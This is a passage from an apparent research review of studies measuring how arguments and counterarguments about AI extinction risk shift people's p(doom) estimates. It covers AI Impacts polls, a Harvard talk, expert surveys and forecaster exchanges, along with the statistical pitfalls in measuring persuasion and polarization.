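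In Chong and Druckman's framing experiments, a weak message sometimes backfired when shown beside a strong opposing one. If the same had happened here, weak counterarguments shown beside strong arguments would have made people more worried. Estimates mostly fell, so either the public found the counterarguments better than the LessWrong reader did, or the arguments were weak too.

### The reversal

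| | Lowered p(doom) | Raised p(doom) | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With counterarguments (40 people) | 21 people (52.5%) | 7 people (17.5%) | 12 people (30%) |
| Without counterarguments (500 people) | 15% | 20% | 65% |

Many participants in the first poll lowered their estimates while describing the argument as fairly compelling, which confused Grace and Young. They came to suspect that the counterarguments listed under each argument were lowering the estimates. They left the counterarguments out of the second and fourth polls, and estimates rose overall in both. In the poll of 500, the average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, excluding people who read the music text. That is much less than the 6.8 points in the Existential Risk Observatory's first study, where people saw whole news items.

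A sign test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 by chance alone. It leaves out the 12 people who did not move and treats the other 28 as coin tosses, equally likely to go up or down. Of the 2²⁸ (268,435,456) possible sequences of tosses, 1,683,218, or about 0.63%, have seven or fewer people moving up. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives about 1.3%.

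The same test gives a weaker result for the poll without counterarguments. About 100 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Because the published percentages are rounded, that 7% could be as low as about 3% or as high as about 15%.

Among people who changed their estimate, 25% raised it when the arguments came with counterarguments, compared with about 57% when they did not. Chance would produce a difference that large well under 1% of the time. These calculations use the published figures and are not part of Grace and Young's analysis.

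### Whether the counterarguments caused the difference

The polls ran one after another, and each participant saw the version in use at the time. Anything else that changed between polls, such as the news or the mix of people who signed up, could have contributed to the reversal.

The answer format is a particular concern because it strongly affected the results. People who used a slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, which Grace attributes to the difficulty of selecting the same number twice. Among people shown counterarguments, 70% changed their estimate, twice the share in the poll of 500. This may be because the counterarguments gave people more to react to, but greater use of sliders would also have produced more changes.

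Sliders alone wouldn't explain why most changes were downward, but people gave substantially lower estimates when they used buttons. Young suggests that buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. If fewer people used buttons in the first poll, more people would have started with high estimates and had more room to lower them. Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high answers to be lower the second time, could then have added to the decline.

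The order of the polls offers some evidence that the counterarguments mattered. Grace and Young removed them from the second and fourth polls, so the third presumably included them. If estimates fell in the first and third polls and rose in the second and fourth, a news story is an unlikely explanation, because its effect would have had to change each time Grace and Young added or removed the counterarguments. But the post gives no separate result for the third poll, and the 40 people may come from both the first and the third.

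No group saw the counterarguments alone, so the polls also fall short of the four-group test.

### Why estimates might fall below where they began

Most people who changed their estimate after reading an argument with its counterargument ended up below their starting point. At first sight, even a counterargument that completely defeats an argument should only return readers to their original estimate. Suppose someone starts at 20%, and the second-species argument alone would have raised their estimate to 25%. If the counterargument about elephants and beetles convinces them that the argument fails, they should go back to 20%.

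One reader of the AI Impacts post called it "embarrassing (as a human)" that counterarguments could reverse the effect so dramatically. The reader suspected that the presence of a counterargument was lowering estimates, regardless of its content, and suggested adding a reply to each one. The reply might reverse the direction again, but the reader hoped it would cancel the effect of seeing a counterargument and leave only the effect of the original argument.

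There are more reasonable explanations. Some participants may already have believed a version of the argument, so a good reply would remove part of the basis for their first estimate. Others may have assumed the argument was the best that worried people could offer. If they had expected a stronger one, its weakness would be a reason to worry less, and the counterarguments would help them notice that weakness.

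People may also have given a high first answer without much thought and lowered it after thinking about it. This should have happened without counterarguments too, but in the poll of 500 slightly more people raised their answer than lowered it. This kind of rethinking could explain the reversal only if counterarguments made people think harder, or if the polls differed in some other way, such as the answer format.

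The order may also have mattered, because participants read the counterarguments after the argument. An experiment could reverse the order for half of the participants.

### Moderation, a win for the rebuttals, or noise

The results do not fit well with moderation in the ordinary sense, where everyone moves towards the middle. The average estimate across the polls was more than twice the median, so most people were below the average. If everyone had moved towards the average, more people would have raised their estimates than lowered them.

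The counts fit better with the counterarguments having had the stronger effect, so that reading both sides left people less worried than before. This could still have narrowed the gap between worried and unworried people, because those who start with low estimates have less room to fall. If reading both sides halves the odds everyone gives to extinction, a person at 10% drops to about 5% and a person at 50% drops to about 33%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 28, although both people gave the texts the same weight.

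The counts don't rule out polarization either. If the seven people who raised their estimates were among the most worried at the start, and the 21 who lowered theirs were among the least worried, the two groups' estimates moved further apart.

Grace and Young made their data public, so researchers could check this by sorting participants by their first estimate. Their post reports how many people raised or lowered their estimates, but not how this depended on their first estimate. Only 40 people saw counterarguments, and splitting them in half by first estimate would leave about 14 people in each half who changed their answer, so only a very lopsided pattern would stand out.

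The 21-to-7 split is unlikely to be pure noise, but many individual answers look noisy. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness but lowered their p(doom) from 26% to 0%, explaining that most people expect future technology to do good. In the poll of 500 people, 15% lowered their estimate after seeing an argument for worrying more. Some may have reacted against the argument, while others may have meant to give the same estimate but misplaced the slider.

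The buttons also introduced noise because Grace and Young calculated averages by treating each range as roughly its geometric mean, the square root of the lowest value multiplied by the highest. The 1–5% button therefore counts as about 2.2% and the 5–25% button as about 11.2%. If someone's true estimate rose from 4% to 6%, it would count as a rise of about 9 points, while a rise from 6% to 24% would count as no change. An average rise of 1.3 points is small compared with these errors, though they should partly cancel out across hundreds of people.

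The most likely reading is that the counterarguments outweighed the arguments, but it rests on 40 people and a comparison that was not randomized.

### The argument about music

As a control, Grace and Young used a text whose only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to making music. They introduced it, like the real arguments, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity. It ranked third from last at raising p(doom), ahead of two of the ten real arguments.

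The music text's low rank is weak evidence that the real arguments worked, because the text would rank in the bottom three about 27% of the time (3 in 11) even if all eleven texts had the same effect.

Comparing the actual changes would not settle the question. If the 500 participants were spread evenly across the texts, about 45 read the one about music. If changes in p(doom) had a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the music group and everyone else would be uncertain by about 3 points either way, more than twice the 1.3-point rise.

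The text was not a neutral control either. Its introduction told participants that AI might threaten humanity, which could have worried some of them. Others may have noticed that music has nothing to do with extinction and concluded that the case for worrying was weak. A description of how AI systems work that doesn't mention a threat would be a better comparison.

The music text was rated third most compelling of the eleven texts, all of which averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5. Grace found this discouraging because it suggests that the public may not distinguish arguments from irrelevant statements. But people may have rated only how convincing they found the claim that AI will help to make music, which is easy to accept without thinking it has anything to do with extinction.

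Grace found that compellingness was only loosely related to changes in p(doom), which supports the doubts about the Seismic message test. Respondents rated the text about music more compelling than most of the real warnings, so a campaigner relying on those ratings would have preferred it.

### The argument from expert opinion

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising p(doom). Grace found this interesting because people constantly cite experts in public to justify concern about extinction.

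A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested that the number in the argument anchored participants, pulling their estimates towards it. Participants read that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction, while the typical participant's own estimate was 11%. The reader doubted that the median person really believes there is a one-in-nine chance of human extinction. They thought people give higher figures than they believe, and that the 5% example would lower those figures.

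The anchor may have been even lower, since an August 2024 version of the list, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, gives the experts' figure as "0.4% to 5%".

The fall in estimates may be a reasonable response to the evidence. A person who believes the risk is 24% and learns that experts typically say 5% has a good reason to lower their estimate. If so, participants lowered their estimates because they trusted the experts. This is a backfire if the argument was meant to increase worry, but not if it was meant to move people towards the number it presented as the experts' view.

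Researchers could test the anchoring explanation with the public data. If it is right, estimates should have fallen mainly among people who started above 5%, and stayed the same or risen among those who started below it. A new experiment could also test it by giving people the same text with a figure of 5%, 30% or no figure.

LessWrong users also put expert opinion last when they voted on whether each argument was compelling. Anchoring can't easily explain that result, because the voters were not estimating a probability. Some commenters argued that AI experts had a poor forecasting record and that their predictions changed greatly with the wording of the question.

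The rest of the ranking could easily change if the poll were repeated. With about 45 people per text and the same standard deviation of 10 points, each average would be uncertain by about 3 points either way. The three most effective arguments were about human activity getting out of hand, and the next three were about powerful new AI agents. The arguments that Grace and Young considered worst did roughly worst, which suggests that the order is not entirely random.

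### The missing randomized test

No randomized study from 2023 to 2026 appears to have given some people an AI extinction argument alone and others the same argument with a rebuttal. This is less certain for split-sample polls, in which a pollster gives each half of the sample a different version of a question, because a poll on many subjects could include such a comparison without attracting much notice.

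Two studies come close to comparing extinction arguments shown with and without counterarguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* randomly assigned AI experts texts to read, but none of the texts argued against extinction risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard, but had no comparison group that heard only one side.

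Grace and Young's materials would make a randomized test fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask all participants for their p(doom), then run the four-group test, giving a neutral text about AI to the group that sees neither side. A fifth group could read the argument, the counterarguments and a reply, to test whether people respond to the last objection they see. Everyone should use the same answer format, preferably a text box, since buttons hide small changes and sliders create accidental changes.

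If changes in p(doom) had a standard deviation of 10 points, each group would need about 250 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-point difference between two groups:

2 × (2.8 × 10 / 2.5)² ≈ 250

The four main groups would need about 1,000 people in total, twice as many as the largest AI Impacts poll had. Testing for moderation or polarization would take about 4,000, enough to detect a 2.5-point difference between the effects on initially worried and unworried people if each made up half the sample.

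## Two-sided talks and exchanges, and audiences who know the subject

The AI Impacts polls gave people a few sentences on each side. Other researchers have used longer exchanges or studied people who already knew the arguments. A Harvard audience became more worried after a talk about extinction and a conversation that included counterarguments. AI experts who read a short text, and forecasters who argued with each other for eight weeks, changed their views much less.

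### The Harvard event

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a book talk that Nate Soares gave at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spent about 13 minutes summarizing the case that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, of Harvard's physics department, then talked with him for about 35 minutes, drawing out his arguments and raising counterarguments Kestin had collected beforehand. For example, Kestin asked whether language models might be easier to align with human goals because they learn from human writing, an objection that one LessWrong reader had noticed was missing from the AI Impacts list. The audience then asked questions for about 13 minutes.

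Kestin and Soares polled the audience anonymously before and after. They asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Of about 180 attendees, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

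The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Twenty-nine people raised their answer, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. A split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 8,600 tries.

The median overstates the change, because it can jump a whole range when only a few people cross the 60% line. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Attendees also became slightly more confident in their estimates, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's statement was already 93%, which left little room for an increase, and it rose to 96%. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

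### Familiarity and starting estimates

After the event, Kestin and Soares also asked how much people had previously heard or read about these arguments.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Average change in p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
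| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

The last row includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject and moved up.

Only two of the ten self-described experts moved down, which could easily be chance. The stronger evidence is that none of them moved up, while nine of the 15 people with little familiarity did. If the two groups had been equally likely to move up, a difference this large would occur about 0.3% of the time, although this compares the two most extreme groups.

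Before the event, familiarity was not significantly related to p(doom). Afterwards, people with greater familiarity tended to give lower estimates, with a correlation of −0.25.

Starting estimates did not significantly predict who moved, so this was not attitude polarization, though weak polarization could have gone unnoticed because only 35 people moved. People who started above 95% could not choose a higher range.

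Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could engage better with questions in the conversation, such as the one about language models. A simpler explanation is that experts had already heard most of what Soares said and had taken it into account. This fits the figures better, since eight of the ten experts did not change their position, and neither did three-quarters of the people who had heard a great deal about the subject. If the counterarguments had been especially persuasive to well-informed people, more of them should have moved down.

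Another problem is that people rated their familiarity with the subject after the talk. Someone who found the talk eye-opening may have concluded that they had known little beforehand, while someone who found it unremarkable may have felt they already knew the subject well. The talk would then have influenced the familiarity ratings as well as p(doom), producing some of the pattern in the table. Asking about familiarity before the event would have avoided this.

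### The audience and the speaker

People who choose to attend an evening talk with that title are not typical. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, and in a 2024 survey about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. AI researchers who answered a similar question about extinction or disempowerment in 2023 gave a median of 5%, a tenth of the Harvard audience's starting point. Unlike the Harvard audience, though, they were not asked to assume unimpeded development.

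Forty people answered only the first survey. If they had all kept their original estimates, the share who raised their estimates would have been 22% instead of 33%, and the average rise would have been a little over 4 points. The upward trend would have disappeared only if at least 23 of the 40 had lowered their estimates and none had raised them, which seems unlikely.

Without a comparison group, nobody can tell what effect the counterarguments had. The talk alone might have raised the average by 12 points, and the conversation might have lowered it by 6. Or the talk might have had little effect, and most of the increase might have come from Soares's replies to Kestin. A third poll between the talk and the conversation would have helped separate these possibilities, and people already had the survey on their phones.

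The two sides did not get equal treatment either. Soares had 13 minutes to himself and could answer each objection, while nobody on stage argued the skeptical case as their own view. In the AI Impacts polls, the counterarguments came last and nobody answered them, and most people who changed their estimate lowered it. The opposite results could reflect which side spoke last, but the audiences, the arguments and the time people spent on them also differed.

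Soares was the speaker and a co-author of the study, so he was measuring the effect of his own advocacy. He and Kestin published the results for every group of more than one person, including the experts who lowered their estimates. They acknowledge that attendees may have felt pressure to give higher estimates, but they do not mention Soares's double role in their discussion of limitations.

### AI experts who read a short text

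Severin Field tested experts more systematically in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 111 took part, about two-thirds of them academics. Survey software randomly gave each participant one of the three risk passages or the baseline WIRED article described earlier.

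Field asked participants to rate their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a five-point scale before and after reading. He did not ask for p(doom). Their concern rose slightly after reading, but Field found no statistically significant effect and no significant differences between the texts. He suggests that people may be defensive and find it hard to update their beliefs.

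The experiment was too small to support that explanation. Only 87 people got past the text, or about 22 per text if the groups were equal. Suppose changes in a rating had a standard deviation of 0.75 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two texts, the difference would have to be at least

2.8 × 0.75 × √(2/22) ≈ 0.63 points

Combining the three risk passages and comparing them with the WIRED article would lower this to about 0.5 points. In the Zurich experiments, extinction headlines raised capability ratings by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a scale of the same length. Field's experiment would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a 0.25-point effect of one of his texts compared with the WIRED article.

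Another weakness is that twenty-four people left before the final part of the survey. If irritated skeptics were more likely to quit over one text than another, the remaining groups were no longer alike.

Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety tended to be less concerned. For instance, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than people, agreed that badly behaved AI can always just be turned off, compared with 15% of those who knew the term well. He suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

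But the causation could run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and his sample included safety researchers who had chosen to work on the problem. The correlations are also weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation, correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. That accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

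### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

If skepticism came mainly from unfamiliarity, skeptics who studied the arguments at length should become more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute saw little sign of this in a 2022 tournament. AI experts gave a median 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) gave 0.38%, and neither group persuaded the other much. Critics objected that the participants had not engaged with each other enough, and that many may not have heard the arguments for extinction before.

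*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that used a much more intensive format, adversarial collaboration, in which opponents summarize each other's views fairly and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

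The skeptics read an introduction to the case for concern and could question AI risk experts in three seminars. Both groups argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This question is narrower than the Harvard one because it excludes a future in which many people survive under AI control.

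| Group | Measure | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | Median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics | Average | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | Median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned | Average | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about 5 percentage points, or a fifth. Almost all of that came from the concerned group, where six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and a sixth raised theirs only to correct a typing error. The skeptics' median rose but their average fell, so the group did not clearly move in either direction.

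Changes near zero are hard to see in percentage points, so it is useful to compare odds as well. The odds implied by the concerned group's median were about 333 times the skeptics' at the start and 208 times at the end. The groups remained very far apart by either measure.

Much of the narrowing had little to do with the exchange. Three of the six people who lowered their forecasts said governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because of a shift in public awareness "culminating in a public statement by most of the leading figures", apparently the one from the Center for AI Safety. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one now thought people were more likely to survive an AI takeover, and one gave no reason.

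An extinction warning can lower someone's p(doom) without making them less concerned, as the person who went from 60% to 30% shows. Someone who already accepts the argument may take a prominent warning as a sign that governments will act. The Harvard question would largely have hidden this kind of change, because respondents had to assume that AI companies would face little outside intervention.

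### Why the forecasters still disagreed

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement. They found moderate evidence against the first, that the two sides had not engaged with or understood each other. In a final survey, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and its summary of its opponents' case mostly matched the opponents' own. However, a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* pointed out that the skeptics' summary left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival would require many things to go right.

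Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the disagreement either. The participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5 on average.

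They found more support for the other two explanations, which were different long-term expectations and different views of how the world works. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at most economically important mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years.

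The skeptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones on arrival. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an automated analysis of arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, similarly traces most of the disagreement to beliefs about causes and forecasts, and less to moral differences.

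This could explain why more argument had little effect. Skeptics who distrust long chains of reasoning will not be persuaded by another one, but they said they would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. These forecasts date from 2023, so it would be worth asking the same people again whether later progress in AI has changed their views.

The groups were also closer in their level of concern than their forecasts suggest, so a study that measured only p(doom) would miss this agreement. One skeptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

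The project had 11 hand-picked people on each side and no comparison group, so it provides little evidence of how the public would respond. Its participants had also already thought about the subject and had publicly or privately committed to a view. But it does weaken the idea that disagreement about extinction persists only because the two sides have never properly heard each other.

### Debates, deliberation and chatbots

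In June 2023, Bengio and Max Tegmark debated Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell on whether AI research poses an existential threat. The organizer, Munk Debates (2023), reported that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, while the blog Global Nerdy reported a 4% gain for the skeptical side. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* noted that the final voting system had failed and that some people may not have voted by email afterwards, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

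In a deliberative poll, which takes more time over the same task, participants answer questions, discuss the subject and answer again. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) used this approach for rules on how AI assistants should answer difficult questions. More participants said the public had useful insights to offer after the discussions, and more supported a policy after going through it clause by clause. Neither question concerned extinction, and without a comparison group, the increases could partly reflect goodwill towards an exercise the participants had just taken part in.

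Chatbots could make such exchanges easier to study, because they can answer each person's objections and researchers can randomize which side they take. The experiments on conspiracy beliefs in *Just the Facts* (2026) show how to build the comparison groups. Some participants discussed their belief with a chatbot that tried to change their minds, some received a single tailored message, and a control group had a conversation about something irrelevant, such as cats versus dogs. Comparing the first two groups shows whether the back-and-forth matters.

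In other conditions, the researchers told people in advance that the chatbot would try to persuade them, or presented the conversation as a debate. An extinction study could use the same variations to see whether people respond differently to a declared advocate, such as Soares at Harvard, than to someone who seems to be only providing information. It could follow the four-group test, giving the irrelevant conversation to the group that hears neither side.

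## Telling moderation, polarization and backfire from measurement error

If someone says 60% before a debate and 50% after it, the debate may have persuaded them, or they may never have had an exact number in mind. Errors like this can look like moderation, polarization or backfire. Respondents' wish to please the researcher, the limits of the rating scale and the choice of who takes the survey can also create these false patterns.

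### Regression to the mean

Each answer to the p(doom) question mixes a fairly stable opinion with a passing error, such as a careless click or a gloomy mood. The people who give very high answers include many whose error happened to be upwards. Their next error is unlikely to be as large, so their next answer tends to be lower. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and a simple formula approximates it:

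expected second answer = average + stable share × (first answer − average)

Suppose the average is 24%, as in the AI Impacts polls, and 80% of the variation in answers comes from stable differences between people. People who first say 60% would, on average, say 24 + 0.8 × (60 − 24), or about 53%, when asked again, even if they read nothing in between. The last column of the table adds the effect of a message that raises everyone's p(doom) by 3 points.

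| First answer | Expected second answer without a message | Expected second answer after the message |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9% | 12% |
| 24% | 24% | 27% |
| 60% | 53% | 56% |

A before-and-after study of this message would find that unworried people's answers rose by 7 points and very worried people's fell by 4. The researchers might report moderation, or a backfire among the most worried, when the message had raised everyone's answers by the same amount. A randomly assigned comparison group would reveal the mistake, because its worried members would have fallen to 53% without seeing the message.

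Regression to the mean can also hide polarization. Without any message, the gap between the people at 5% and 60% would shrink from 55 points to 44. A message that pushed them 11 points further apart would therefore appear to leave the gap unchanged.

Individual changes are even less reliable. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and 80% of the variance is stable, measurement error alone gives the change between two answers a standard deviation of about 13 points. If the errors are normally distributed, about 35% of people would give a lower answer after a message that raised everyone's true p(doom) by 5 points. A count of people whose answers moved against the message is therefore poor evidence of backfire.

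The 80% figure is an assumption. People who answer twice in one sitting may remember their first number and repeat it, including its error, as many of the AI Impacts participants probably did. Regression would then be smaller than in the table. It should be larger in studies that wait a week between the two answers.

To measure how stable people's answers are, researchers would have to ask the same people twice without showing them anything in between. Polls that report only totals can't show how many people changed their answers, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. This could have happened in 2023, when YouGov repeated a question about AI ending the human race with a slightly different sample and without earlier questions that might have made people more negative about AI. The share who were concerned was almost identical, at 46%. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial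 Intelligence* (2026) would be more useful, because it reports on a panel that answered the same core questions about AI in February–March and June–July. Matching each person's two answers would show how much they vary, although some opinions will really have changed over those months.

Researchers can also reduce the problem by asking about p(doom) in two ways and averaging the answers. If each answer has a stable share of 80% and the errors are independent, the average has a stable share of 89%. Researchers would then expect someone who averages 60% to fall to 56% instead of 53%.

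### Demand effects

A demand effect occurs when respondents guess what a researcher wants to find and answer accordingly. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2019), Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a random share of them what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the experiments' results, and even paying people to answer as expected did not consistently change them.

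In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), the economists Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth also told participants what they expected, this time in 11 standard tasks. They estimated that this typically shifted responses by about 0.13 standard deviations, which is modest, but the effects in the Zurich headline experiments were modest too.

These findings are reassuring about anonymous online experiments in which each person sees one version of a message. They are less reassuring about studies that ask the same question before and after a warning, because the repetition makes the purpose easier to guess. They also don't cover questions that ask people to report the effect themselves, as in Wilson's pilot study, where 80% of participants said his text had made them more supportive of federal AI regulation.

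Respondents may also misjudge what the researcher wants, or resist what they think it is. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws. They tried to word every question neutrally, yet several respondents complained that the survey favored the AI industry, and many felt a need to "push back". Demand effects in AI surveys could therefore lower reported concern as well as raise it.

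An extinction study could test for demand effects with Mummolo and Peterson's method. Researchers would tell some participants that they expect the text to increase worry, tell others that they expect it to reduce worry, and tell the rest nothing. If the text had about the same effect in all three groups, demand effects would be an unlikely explanation for it.

### Ceiling effects

A ceiling effect occurs when people are already near the top of a scale and have little room to move up. Suppose a message would otherwise raise everyone's p(doom) by 10 points. Someone at 20% goes to 30%, but someone at 95% can only go to 100%, so the gap between them shrinks from 75 points to 70. This looks like moderation, but only because the scale ends at 100%.

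The bottom of the scale causes the same problem for rebuttals. Half of the answers in the AI Impacts polls were 11% or lower, so the people who gave them could not have lowered their estimates by more than 11 points, however persuasive they found the counterarguments.

Some policy questions now leave little room for an increase. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 91% of Americans thought it was important to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. An extinction argument could hardly raise either figure, so researchers who used these questions might wrongly conclude that the argument had no effect. Only 38% were "very concerned" that AI could threaten human survival, so an increase in that answer would be easier to detect.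 The Harvard event had the same problem with the Center for AI Safety's statement, which almost everyone there already supported.

Converting p(doom) to odds gives people near zero more room to move, but it can also change whether a gap seems to grow or shrink. Researchers should therefore choose their scale before seeing the data and check whether any apparent moderation disappears on the other scale.

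### Opt-in panels

Most of the AI studies recruited people through services such as Prolific and Positly, whose members sign up to take surveys. Random assignment still makes comparisons within such a sample fair, but the sample's average level of concern may differ from the public's, and so may the average effect if a message works better on the kinds of people who join.

A sample's political balance affects measured concern more now than it did in 2023. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. The latest figures are 61% and 44%. A sample with 74 liberals for every 26 conservatives would have put concern at 43% in 2023, compared with 43.5% in an evenly divided sample. The same mix would now give 57%, compared with 52.5%. That ratio is similar to the split between Biden and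 Trump voters that Wildeford reported for Prolific.

Researchers can correct for this by giving more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. But weighting assumes that the conservatives who join a survey panel think like those who don't, and people who are comfortable filling in online forms for money may also be more comfortable with AI.

Pollsters who select people at random avoid some of these problems. For a survey in May, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) had live interviewers call random landline and cell phone numbers, and the Annenberg panel also uses random selection. Experiments rarely use it, because a random sample large enough to compare several messages would be expensive.

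### How long persuasion lasts

Few of the AI studies measured concern again after the session. Guess and Coppock's follow-ups at least ten days later suggest that some of the effect would remain. If half of it remained, as in the research that Otto cited, the 6.8-point rise in p(doom) in the Existential Risk Observatory's first study would shrink to 3.4 points.

The effects of two texts may also fade at different speeds. Suppose an extinction argument raises p(doom) by 10 points and a rebuttal then lowers it by 7, leaving readers of both 3 points above where they started. If a week later the argument still adds 5 points and the rebuttal subtracts only 1, they will be 4 points above. Measuring only right after reading would overstate the rebuttal's lasting effect.

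Follow-up surveys need many more participants, because halving an effect quadruples the sample needed to detect it. A test that needs 250 people per group to detect an immediate 2.5-point difference would need about 1,000 per group to detect 1.25 points a week later. More people would also drop out, which was already a problem in Field's experiment. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a survey experiment* reports effects at two points in time and checks whether dropouts affected the results, which an AI study could also do.

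### Why polarization needs a larger sample

Researchers can estimate the average effect of reading both sides by comparing everyone who read the texts with everyone who didn't. To find out whether the texts polarized people, they have to estimate the effect separately for initially worried and initially unworried people, then subtract one estimate from the other.

Each of these estimates uses only half the sample, which doubles its variance (the square of its standard error). Subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting a difference as large as the full-sample effect therefore requires a sample four times as large.

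For two equal groups, an 80% chance of detection and the usual 5% cutoff, the total number of people needed is

average effect: 4 × (2.8 / d)²

difference between the effects on the two halves: 16 × (2.8 / d)²

where d is the size of the effect or difference in standard deviations, and the worried and unworried halves are the same size. For d = 0.1, the formulas give about 3,100 and 12,500 people.

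A difference of 0.1 would be large next to a small average effect. If a text moved worried people by 0.15 standard deviations and unworried people by 0.05, the average effect and the difference would both be 0.1. If it moved them by 0.125 and 0.075, the difference would be only 0.05, and detecting it would take about 50,000 people.

The table applies the formulas to some samples researchers have used. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to study why AI has not become a strongly polarizing political issue. Their preregistered experiment was about jobs and the economy, not extinction, but it is an example of a large survey experiment on AI.

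| Sample | People in the comparison | Smallest detectable average effect | Smallest detectable difference between halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field's experts, two of the four texts | 44 | 0.84 | 1.7 |
| AI Impacts' largest poll, if split into two equal groups | 500 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Zurich Study 1, two of the four groups | 1,500 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Zurich Study 3, two of the four groups | 2,400 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
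| Boffa and colleagues, if split into two equal groups | 11,418 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The last two columns are in standard deviations. Even the largest Zurich experiment could have reliably detected polarization only if the two halves' responses had differed by at least about twice the smallest average effect it could detect. The Harvard event and the forecasters' exchange are missing from the table because they had no comparison group.

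Asking about p(doom) beforehand can reduce the required sample sizes. If people's exact first answers explain half of the remaining variation in their final answers, adjusting for them halves the required samples, to about 1,600 and 6,300. Researchers can also estimate how the effect changes with people's first answers instead of splitting people at the median, which treats someone at 12% the same as someone at 90% if both are above it. If first answers are normally distributed and the effect changes linearly with them, this would reduce the 12,500 to about 8,000 before any other adjustment.

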